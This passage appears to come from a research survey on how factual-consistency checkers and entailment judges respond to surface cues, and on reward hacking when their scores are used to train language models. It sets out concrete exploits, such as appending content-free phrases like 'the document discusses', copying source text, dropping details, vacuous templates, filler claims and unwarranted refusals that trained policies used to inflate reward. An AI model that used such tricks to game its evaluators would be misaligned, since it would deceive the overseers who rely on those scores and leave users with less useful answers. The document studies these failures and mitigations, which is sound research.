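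## Surface cues and empty phrases that raise consistency scores

Most of the word-level attacks in the previous section made classifiers less likely to predict "entailment". Some surface cues, such as words shared with the source, make entailment judges more likely to predict it, and a policy can put these cues into every output. Several widely used consistency checkers even give a summary a higher score when it ends with a sentence that has no factual content.

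### Label clues in the hypothesis

For each premise in SNLI and MultiNLI, a crowd worker wrote one hypothesis that the premise entails, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. Many workers used the same few tricks, so the hypothesis alone often reveals its label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradictory hypothesis was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The word "not" suggests the label "contradiction" even without the premise.

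Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%, compared with 35%. To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

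PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))]

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero if the two are unrelated, and log 2, or about 0.69, if the word is twice as common under that label as it is overall. Negations such as "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, probably because the workers who wrote the hypotheses used them to replace specific words such as "dog" and "beach". Length was also a clue, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with five or fewer words were entailments.

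Classifiers that read both the premise and the hypothesis still use these clues. ESIM, the network fooled by the word "nobody" in the previous section, correctly classified 92.6% of the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved, but only 71.3% of the others. The other pairs may also be harder for unrelated reasons. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes a more direct test, which replaced every premise with "Something is happening." A RoBERTa classifier still scored 23.3 points higher on hypotheses with label clues than on those without.

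Surface cues for entailment are weaker than those for contradiction. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model had an average confidence of 0.84 for contradiction and 0.58 for entailment. This may be another reason trigger searches found strong triggers for "contradiction" but not for "entailment". A policy could still raise its score a little by avoiding negation and writing short, general sentences. Part of that increase would be deserved, because a source is more likely to support a general claim than a specific one.

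Filtering the data does not easily remove the clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a new clue. Having language models write the hypotheses may not solve the problem either. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one language model's data did much better on other language models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models leave similar clues. Methods such as VAULT, which retrain a classifier on model-written hypotheses, could therefore introduce new shortcuts.

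### Word overlap mistaken for entailment

In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that appear in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses are entailed. A classifier can therefore do well on these pairs without considering how the words fit together.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to detect this shortcut. Every hypothesis in its 30,000 pairs reuses words from the premise, but the premise entails only half of them. The pairs test three versions of the shortcut:

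| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made of the premise's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Any unbroken run of words follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Any complete clause or phrase follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Four classifiers trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, labelled almost all the pairs "entailment". On the pairs that were not entailed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT accepted every hypothesis that swapped the premise's subject and object, such as "The lawyer called the judge" when the premise was "The judge called the lawyer".

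Few training examples discourage classifiers from using the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MultiNLI examples that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a classifier could handle them with a separate rule about negation. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the problem.

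Later training methods have also reduced this word-overlap bias, but not reliably. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinary BERT classifier scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailed word-overlap pairs in HANS. Training that gave less weight to examples solvable by shortcuts raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 19 points.

Larger language models have the same weakness. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI correctly rejected 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed HANS pairs. The paper's training method raised these figures to 47.5% and 50.3%, still no better than guessing. A judge trained on more data might do better. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists high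 word overlap among the features that make language models favour "entailment". Another is a hypothesis more than five words shorter than the premise, as almost every summary sentence is when compared with its source.

The next section covers how far training encourages a policy to copy words from its source.

### How much consistency checkers depend on surface features

The HANS sentences are artificial, and developers who score summaries usually use models built for that purpose. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, a study revised in 2025, tested six of them:

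| Checker | How it scores a summary |
|---|---|
| QuestEval | Generates questions and compares the answers from the summary and the source |
| SummaC-Conv | Runs an NLI classifier on pairs of source and summary sentences and combines the results |
| UniEval | Asks a fine-tuned T5 language model yes-or-no questions |
| AlignScore | Uses a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on several tasks to judge whether the texts agree |
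| MiniCheck | Uses a Flan-T5 language model fine-tuned on synthetic examples |
| ChatGPT-DA | Prompts GPT-4o-mini to give a score directly |

To find out which summaries a checker could judge from surface features alone, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network on human verdicts. It saw no text, only numbers such as the overlap in word pairs, the share of the summary's named entities that appear in the source, the share of new words and the ratio of the two lengths. The network gave each summary a probability p of being faithful, and its confidence was |p − 0.5|. They then sorted the summaries into three groups:

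- Easy: the network was right, with confidence in the top 80%.
- Medium: the network was right or wrong, with confidence in the bottom 20%.
- Hard: the network was wrong, with confidence in the top 80%.

A summary with p = 0.95 would thus be easy if human annotators called it faithful and hard if they did not.

All six checkers separated faithful from unfaithful summaries best in the easy group and worse in the hard one. The performance of QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply. The other four did better on medium cases but still performed poorly on hard ones. This suggests the checkers rely partly on the same features as the network. But the hard group probably also contains more than its share of annotation mistakes, because a wrong human label can make a correct prediction look wrong. Even a perfect checker would then score lower there.

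### Corrections compared with harmless rewrites

A good checker should raise its score when an error is corrected and keep it the same when only the wording changes. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this on faulty summaries and minimally edited, corrected versions of them. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the faulty summaries in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing, substituting synonyms or shuffling sentences. In another version, the model added an irrelevant sentence from the source.

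Only ChatGPT-DA consistently distinguished corrections from harmless changes. QuestEval hardly responded to corrections. The other four checkers scored faulty summaries much higher after the model added a source sentence, which often raised the score as much as correcting the error did. This is partly an effect of averaging. If a checker averages over sentences, a summary consisting of one unsupported sentence scores 0, but adding one sentence copied from the source raises the score to 0.5. The checker correctly scores the added sentence as supported, but the original error remains.

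MiniCheck and UniEval also often lowered their scores when a rewrite used negation to express the same meaning. This fits the association between negative words and the "contradiction" label in NLI data, though the study did not test that explanation. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) found the same weakness on stories, court judgments and scientific papers. Scores from a larger version of MiniCheck changed least across seven kinds of rewrite, but the model still had trouble with negation, especially in the court judgments.

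Long documents add a further risk of false acceptances. Mujahid and colleagues retrieved several passages for each summary sentence and kept the best score:

score(s) = max over k of M(s, dₖ)

where M is the checker and dₖ is the k-th passage. An unsupported sentence then needs only one lucky match. If a checker wrongly accepted it against 5% of passages, and these errors were independent, checking ten passages would give it a 40% chance of passing. Real errors are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

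Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, examined five checkers on 11 datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased outputs. A policy trained on such a checker's scores can raise its reward by staying close to the source's wording, even if a paraphrase would be just as accurate.

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) measures how well a checker detects a single error. Annotators inserted one error into a news summary with as little editing as possible. In one task they were told which type of error to insert, and in the other they chose freely. Different edits to the summaries of 200 articles produced 889 pairs of an original and a faulty version. In one pair, the source valued some drugs at more than $105 million, but the faulty summary said $250 million. The number 250 did appear in the source, but as a weight in kilograms. The table shows how often each metric scored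 the faulty version lower.

| Metric | Assigned error type | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore (likelihood of the summary given the source) | 91.9% | 93.4% |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| ROUGE-2 (overlap in word pairs) | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| FactCC (classifier trained to detect inconsistencies) | 59.5% | 48.0% |

SummaC, which uses an NLI classifier, did little better than counting shared word pairs when choosing between a correct and an incorrect version of the same text. This test resembles GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. If a GRPO group contained both versions, SummaC would fail to favour the correct one in about 30% of cases.

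BARTScore's advantage disappears when one threshold has to work for every document. Ma and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen faithful summary scored higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, usually from a different article. With BARTScore, the faithful summary scored higher only 60.1% of the time for assigned errors and 57.4% for freely chosen ones. BARTScore could therefore work reasonably well for ranking summaries of one article but poorly for a reward that requires every summary to pass the same threshold.

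### Phrases that say nothing about the source

If checkers respond to surface features, adding the right features should raise their scores. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries for each checker. These included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence claiming that the summary is consistent with the document, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." The wording varied slightly by checker.

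Although neither phrase contains a fact from the source, replacing a whole summary with one of them raised the scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by more than 0.2 on average. Adding a phrase to the end of an existing summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error. For these four checkers, the gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries from small models, such as Llama-7B, and those from much stronger models, such as GPT-4. ChatGPT-DA's scores barely changed.

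Individual scores can move much further. The examples below are from the study, but Ramprasad and Wallace call them cherry-picked, so they do not represent typical effects.

| Checker | Original claim | Score | Phrase alone | Claim plus phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition. | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
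| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding offers benefits in terms of confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | Water exhibits a phenomenon known as "structural memory." | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The PlayStation date is correct, so that example shows that an empty phrase can raise a score, but not necessarily that it can get a false claim accepted. With a threshold of 0.5, the phrase would change the verdict from fail to pass for every checker in the table except MiniCheck, whose score stays just below the threshold.

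For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score almost exactly equals the average of the claim's score and the phrase's score. For MiniCheck, (0.005 + 0.98) / 2 is 0.49. If this pattern held, three copies of the phrase would raise the score of the MiniCheck example to about 0.74. AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scored their combined texts above the average, so the phrase seems to affect how they score the whole text.

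Averaging matters partly because the phrase itself doesn't score low. A checker measures only whether the source supports a sentence, and "the document discusses" is hard to call unsupported because it contains almost no factual claims. Ramprasad and Wallace therefore recommend also scoring whether the output covers the source's main content.

Ramprasad and Wallace also discuss the objection that these inputs are out of distribution, meaning that they differ from the checkers' training data, so nobody should expect sensible scores. They reply that people present such checkers as suitable for any document and summary. The objection is even weaker when the score is a reward, because training moves the policy towards unusual outputs if they score well. A KL penalty might do little to prevent this, since "The summary entails the information the document discusses" is ordinary English. However,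 the study tested only fixed phrases chosen in advance and did not train a policy, so it does not show that a policy would discover them. Short strings can also fool language models that grade answers against a reference, as a later section describes.

### Judges that resist these cues better

Entailment models still detect changes of meaning better than many alternatives. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2023) compared NLI-based metrics with others, including BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts' word representations. In each test, a metric scored a correct paraphrase of a reference text and a version that kept the reference's wording but introduced an error. If the reference said that trade exceeded "$100 billion", for example, the metric had to score "one hundred billion dollars" higher than "$814 billion".

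When translations were compared with a reference, the two NLI metrics rated the correct text above the faulty one in 85.0% and 86.6% of cases, while the other metrics did so in 32.9% to 78.4%. When summaries were compared with their source documents, the rates were 72.0% and 62.4% for the NLI metrics and 42.7% and 29.6% for the two other metrics. A rate below 50% means that a metric usually gave the faulty text the higher score, probably because that text shared more words with the original.

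Most of the *MENLI* errors add, remove or replace words, while HANS mainly rearranges or extracts words already in the premise. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. When Chen and Eger shuffled a sentence's words, misspelled one or broke subject-verb agreement, the NLI metrics mostly performed at chance. Chen and Eger did not test empty phrases.

Chen and Eger took a weighted average of an NLI metric and a standard one. On translation, an NLI weight of 0.2 to 0.3 improved robustness by 14% to 16% and agreement with human ratings by 5% to 6%. For summaries, the best NLI weight was 0.8.

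Prompted language models can also serve as judges. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared methods for detecting hallucinations on the outputs of 37 language models and found that language model judges, particularly GPT-4, performed best overall. But such a judge may rely on facts learned in training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles and altered versions that contained false claims. If an altered article says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, a summary that places it in Paris is true, but the article does not support it.

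With unaltered articles, GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. With altered articles, the rate rose to about 3%, and the average gap between the two scores narrowed. The rate is still low, but the error follows a pattern, so a policy could exploit it by adding well-known facts that the source does not mention, especially when the source is fictional, outdated or wrong.

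A test of a larger model also found few false acceptances. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) asked models to write an explanation that reconciles two statements that seem contradictory. For "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday", one such explanation is that she buys it for her coworkers. The judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, accepts an explanation if it does not contradict the premise and the premise and explanation together entail the hypothesis.

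Chan and colleagues tested the judge with explanations that sounded relevant and reused words from the two statements but did not resolve the contradiction. The judge accepted 2.05% of those written by a language model and three of the 50 written by hand (6%). Because the second sample is so small, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The test did not include empty explanations or any optimised against the judge.

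The judge made more mistakes on ordinary model-written explanations. In 79 cases where two human annotators agreed, it matched their verdict 82.3% of the time. A low error rate on one set of deliberately bad answers therefore does not mean the judge is equally reliable elsewhere.

Chan and colleagues also used this judge to train a small model. An explanation earned a reward of 0.5 if it was neutral towards the premise and, together with it, entailed the hypothesis. The reward rose to 1 if the premise also entailed the explanation. That higher reward is hard to earn honestly. For premise p, explanation e and hypothesis h,

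P(h | p) ≥ P(e | p) · P(h | p, e)

If both probabilities on the right are 0.8, the hypothesis has at least a 64% chance of being true given the premise alone. But Chan and colleagues trained on pairs that human annotators had most often labelled "contradiction". The highest reward may therefore go mainly to ambiguous pairs or to explanations that the judge scored wrongly. The trained model still improved on two tests of reasoning about stories, and on one of them its score rose from 38.4% to between 40.5% and 43.5%.

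## What a model learns when an entailment score is its reward

A policy trained on an entailment score usually makes fewer unsupported statements. It also learns anything else that raises the score, such as leaving out details or copying sentences from the source. The first large experiment, on news summaries, found a real improvement and early signs of these shortcuts. Later experiments with longer answers produced policies whose answers scored almost perfectly but contained very little information.

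### Entailment as a reward for news summaries

In 2023, Roit and colleagues trained summarizers on XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news articles. Each article's opening sentence serves as the reference summary and the rest as the source. The opening sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and earlier research had found that the source entailed only 20% of the reference summaries. A model that imitates these summaries therefore learns to add unsupported details.

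The starting policy was a model of this kind, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model. The judge was another T5 model of the same size, trained on Adversarial NLI to output "1" if the article entailed the summary and "0" if it did not. The reward was the log-probability of "1" with a KL penalty, whose weight α was 0.2 for one policy and 0.1 for another. The α = 0.1 policy also sampled its summaries more randomly during training, so the two policies differ in more than the penalty weight.

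| | Before reward training | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the judge passed | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Raters: article supports everything in the summary | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Raters: summary captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters: summary is concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-1) | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

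Three people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles and were told to answer "no" for even a slight fault. By their ratings, the α = 0.1 policy wrote fully supported summaries twice as often as the starting model. Using the same judge only to filter the training data helped much less, raising the share of supported summaries to 31.3%. The policy does not meet the strict definition of reward hacking in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, because true correctness rose along with the judge's acceptance rate.

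The judge still accepted far more summaries than the raters did. If the 100 articles are typical of the test set, at least 38% of all summaries passed the judge but failed with the raters, which is two in five of those the judge accepted. Before training, the same calculation gives at least 37% and nearly three in five. The judge's approval therefore became somewhat more reliable, but the minimum number of unsupported summaries it accepted hardly changed. Training seems to have removed mainly the errors that the judge could detect. Some of the gap between the judge and the raters may reflect the strict instructions and ordinary disagreement, since all three raters agreed on only 60% of the examples.

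Roit and colleagues found that, by majority vote, 39 of the α = 0.1 policy's 100 summaries still contained something the article did not support. In 28 of them, the fault was a small addition, typically a name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The judge had accepted most of these summaries, perhaps because it relied on facts learned in training instead of the article. Ramprasad and Wallace later found a milder form of this weakness in GPT-4o-mini.

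### Dropped details

To see how summaries came to pass, Roit and colleagues followed 200 articles through the training of the α = 0.2 policy and compared its summaries every 4,000 steps. They examined 60 cases in which the judge's verdict flipped from one checkpoint to the next, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". A summary could change in more than one way:

| Change | Cases |
|---|---|
| Dropped a detail, such as a time, place or cause | 27 |
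| Changed the main claim | 16 |
| Replaced a detail with a broader description | 13 |
| Replaced one detail with another | 8 |

In one case, the policy replaced the statement that two astronauts had landed in Florida with the statement that they had returned to Earth. In another, it still reported two arrests after a boy's death at a water park, but no longer said that the police suspected manslaughter.

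Dropping a detail raises the reward because a summary is entailed only if every part of it is. Suppose a summary contains four details, and each has a 90% probability of being supported by the source, independently of the others. The probability that the source supports all four is about 66%, so the reward is log 0.66, or −0.42. Removing one detail, even a correct one, raises the probability to 73% and the reward to −0.32.

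Readers also gain up to a point, as the ratings for conciseness and main ideas suggest, but the smallest model that Roit and colleagues trained went past that point. They trained versions of T5 with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters using the same settings. The judge's pass rate rose for all three, but the smallest model's summaries shrank to half the length of the references, while the other models' summaries changed length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model assigns a lower probability to uninformative summaries, so the KL penalty discourages them more. Size can't be the whole explanation, because another policy with 220 million parameters in the same paper kept its summaries at 17.7 tokens, compared with 20.5 before training.

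None of these policies began copying whole passages. The XSum references are single sentences worded differently from the article, so the starting model seldom copied and training had little copying to reinforce. The results with planted triggers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also depended on the policy's initial behavior.

### Why the share of supported sentences favors copying

Pham and colleagues studied a setting where models copy a lot from the start. The task is to answer a question in a few sentences, in the model's own words, using only several retrieved passages. The reward is the share of the answer's sentences that a consistency checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, classifies as supported.

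Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it lies in a run of five words that also appears in the passages. The copy share of an answer is the share of its words that are copied. A sentence is "copied" if at least half its words are, and "authored" otherwise. The reward favors copying because the passages nearly always support a sentence taken from them. Suppose that an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a authored, and that the checker supports a share s_c of the copied ones and s_a of the authored ones. The reward is then

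R = (n_c·s_c + n_a·s_a) / n

Writing ρ for the share of copied sentences, n_c/n, gives

R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The reward increases linearly with ρ, the share of copied sentences, whenever the checker supports copied sentences more often than authored ones. Before training, the checker supported 84.7% of authored sentences (s_a) and 95.8% of copied ones (s_c) in answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. At those rates, a ten-sentence answer with three copied sentences would earn 0.847 + 0.3 × 0.111, or 0.880. With seven copied sentences it would earn 0.925, and with ten 0.958, even though the model's own sentences would have become no more reliable.

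For all four models and four question sets that Pham and colleagues sampled, answers that copied more tended to score higher than other answers to the same question. Picking the best of eight answers therefore raised the copy share even before any training. The difference is not just a quirk of the checker, since human annotators of a separate collection, RAGTruth, found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

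The preference extends to sentences that only resemble the source. Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences into three equal groups by their similarity to the closest sentence in the passages. The checker judged 74.8% of the least similar group supported, 86.2% of the middle group and 91.4% of the most similar. Some of that difference probably arises because a model that stays close to its source is less likely to make mistakes. Some may come from the bias against paraphrase that Godbole and Jia found in other checkers.

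### Almost perfect scores and worse answers

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO and no KL penalty. On ASQA, the reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while the copy share rose from 38.8% to 72.8% and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. By the end, 81% of answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. The exact-match score, which measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text, fell from 45.5% to 27.6%, so the answers became less useful even to readers who don't mind copied text.

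Copying explains only part of the increase. An answer copied in full would score only 95.8% under the formula at the original support rates. The rest probably came from writing less, since a policy that writes one short sentence can produce the one the checker is least likely to reject.

Llama-3.1-8B learned a different solution. Its reward reached 99.8%, but its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. Its answers came to follow a template whose most common sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." If the question is about a film, the first sentence is true and the passages support it, but it tells the reader nothing useful. The exact-match score fell from 35.2% to 0.5%.

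### Penalties that open other shortcuts

The natural response is to add a penalty for the unwanted behavior. Pham and colleagues tried two. One was the usual KL penalty, and the other charged the policy for copying directly:

R − λ·c(y)

Here c(y) is the answer's copy share, and λ is the difference between s_c and s_a on the training questions, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B. With this λ, a copied sentence should earn no more on average than an authored one. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of existing answers and makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely.

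In the table, a "vacuous" sentence is one that the checker accepts even when it sees only the question and no passages.

| Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA | Reward | Exact match | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1% | 45.5% | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 73.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 98.9% | 27.6% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 13.7 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3% | 41.8% | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% | 60.0 |
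| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0% | 20.2% | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 36.9 |
| DPO | 94.6% | 41.8% | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% | 55.7 |

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the policy refused questions more than twice as often, and the answers it did give were shorter and less informative. The same penalty also failed with other models. Averaged over five question sets, Qwen3.5-4B refused 43.9% of questions and the two Llama models copied more than before. Pham and colleagues argue that changing the penalty's coefficient would not solve the problem, because a stronger penalty reduces both the shortcut and the gain in reward.

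The copy penalty stopped the copying, but the policy then declined almost two thirds of the questions, typically by stating that the passages did not contain the answer. Such a refusal copies nothing, so it earns the full reward of 1 if the checker accepts it, while a fully copied and supported answer earns at most 0.929. The average reward was 92.0%, which is possible with so many refusals only if the checker accepted most of them. The vacuous share of 67.4% suggests that the checker accepted refusals based on the question alone, which does not contain the answer.

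DPO also increased copying, even when the two answers in each training pair copied almost equally. In that case the increase was smaller, from 38.8% to 44.9%.

### Crediting only what the model writes

GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and the other has two supported sentences, neither copied, and one unsupported sentence. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Training makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two supported sentences less likely. The second answer would also have earned a reward of 1 without its unsupported sentence.

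Pham and colleagues measured how often this happens in answers from untrained models. Among sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones. It would do the same for only slightly more, 75.5%, of the authored ones that the passages supported and that added information beyond the question.

Their repair, called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives each sentence its own credit. A sentence must pass three tests:

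- Copying: less than half of its words lie in runs copied from the passages.
- Vacuity: the checker does not accept the sentence when it sees only the question.
- Support: the checker gives the sentence a probability above 0.5 when it sees the passages.

A sentence that fails any test gets zero. One that passes all three gets

φ(p) = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

where p is the checker's probability that the passages support it. The credit is about 0.26 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1, so the policy still gains from writing sentences that the checker is more sure about.

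ASC then compares each sentence with all the sentences in all the answers to that question. The advantage of sentence s is

a_s = (r_s − μ) / (σ + ε)

where r_s is its credit, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the credits, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example above, suppose the four good sentences each have a credit of 1 and the copied and unsupported ones have 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47, so the good sentences get about +0.71 and the other two −1.41. A sentence that fails a test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any sentence earned credit.

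The next table compares versions of Qwen3.5-9B, with results averaged over five question sets. "Error rate" is the share of authored sentences that Gemma-4-31B, a judge not used in training, labeled unsupported. "Supported" is the number of authored sentences per answer that a second checker, also not used in training, labeled supported. Every training run here included the KL penalty. "Sentence reward" scores and compares individual sentences as ASC does, but without the copying and vacuity tests or the graded credit.

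| Training | Error rate | Supported | Copy share | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| Original reward | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has the lowest error rate because the policy writes almost nothing that could be wrong. ASC reduced errors while the model wrote more. Across four models and five question sets, it lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. The ASC policy averaged 90.6% on the original reward, against 92.7% for the KL-penalised policy, so a developer who tracked only that score would have thought the better policy was worse.

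Two language-model judges rated ASC's answers about as good as the untrained models'. People preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, with the rest tied. Copying and vacuity each needed a separate test. When Pham and colleagues removed the copying test, the copy share rose to 33.3%. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on a set of expert-written questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

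ASC gives no credit for refusing, so the policy also answers questions that the passages cannot answer. In 181 cases where the untrained model had rightly refused, the judge usually preferred the refusal, and ASC's answer won only 32.3% of the comparisons. Close paraphrases also pass the copying test. A policy could in principle exploit this, but policies trained with ASC wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained model in 17 of 20 settings. Pham and colleagues ran each baseline only once and trained models of up to nine billion parameters, so a stronger policy or longer training might still defeat the tests.

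### True claims that do not answer the question

None of ASC's three tests checks whether a sentence is relevant. This matters more when the judge can draw on the whole web than when a search has already selected passages about the question, because the web supports an almost unlimited number of statements that could go in any answer.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a reward of this kind. An automatic tool called VeriScore splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports each claim. The full reward is

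R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·w

where T is the number of claims and F the number supported. The first term measures precision and the second rewards detail. The third is for relevance and overall quality, with w equal to 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added the relevance term in response to an early experiment without it. Asked about Leon Wildes, the policy replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They point out that in the extreme case, a model could score very well by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question.

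They trained separate policies with different parts of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
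| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The policy with the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims wrote the least preferred answers. It had added general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. At λ = 0.01 the detail term is very small, and going from 23.5 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.005 to the reward, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the drop in preference rate. The relevance term restored the preference rate with little loss of precision. These comparisons rely on automatic judges, and no people rated the answers.

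Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found the same trade-off with a different model. Training Qwen3-8B on VeriScore lowered the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The policy had learned to add irrelevant facts and to replace informative details with broad, trivially true statements. These broad statements resemble the template that Llama-3.1-8B learned from a different judge.

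Their alternative gives the whole answer a reward of 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Extra true statements earn nothing, and each one adds a risk of error. This reward lowered the share of incorrect claims further, to 37.5%, and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 53.9. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. A nearly empty answer can also earn the reward, because it contradicts nothing. In an ablation with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this, so a KL penalty is sometimes enough to block a shortcut.

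In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They call supported but irrelevant statements "filler claims" and found that the reward rose with the number of filler claims. One prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The policy wrote that it had no information about him and that garden designers consider climate and soil, then named three famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 for precision, the same as an answer with 13 claims, all supported. A relevant answer with six supported claims out of eight would score 0.67, plus at most 0.1 for relevance.

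This reproduction shows which answers score well, but not that training made filler more common. The untrained model wrote about 1.4 filler claims per biography and the trained one about 1.1. Both counts are probably too high. Two annotators checked a sample of the claims that the automatic filter had marked as irrelevant, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% as irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues ran only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and the reward hardly rose. The evidence that policies learn to produce filler therefore comes mainly from the two longer training experiments.

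### Wrong verdicts and wrong objectives

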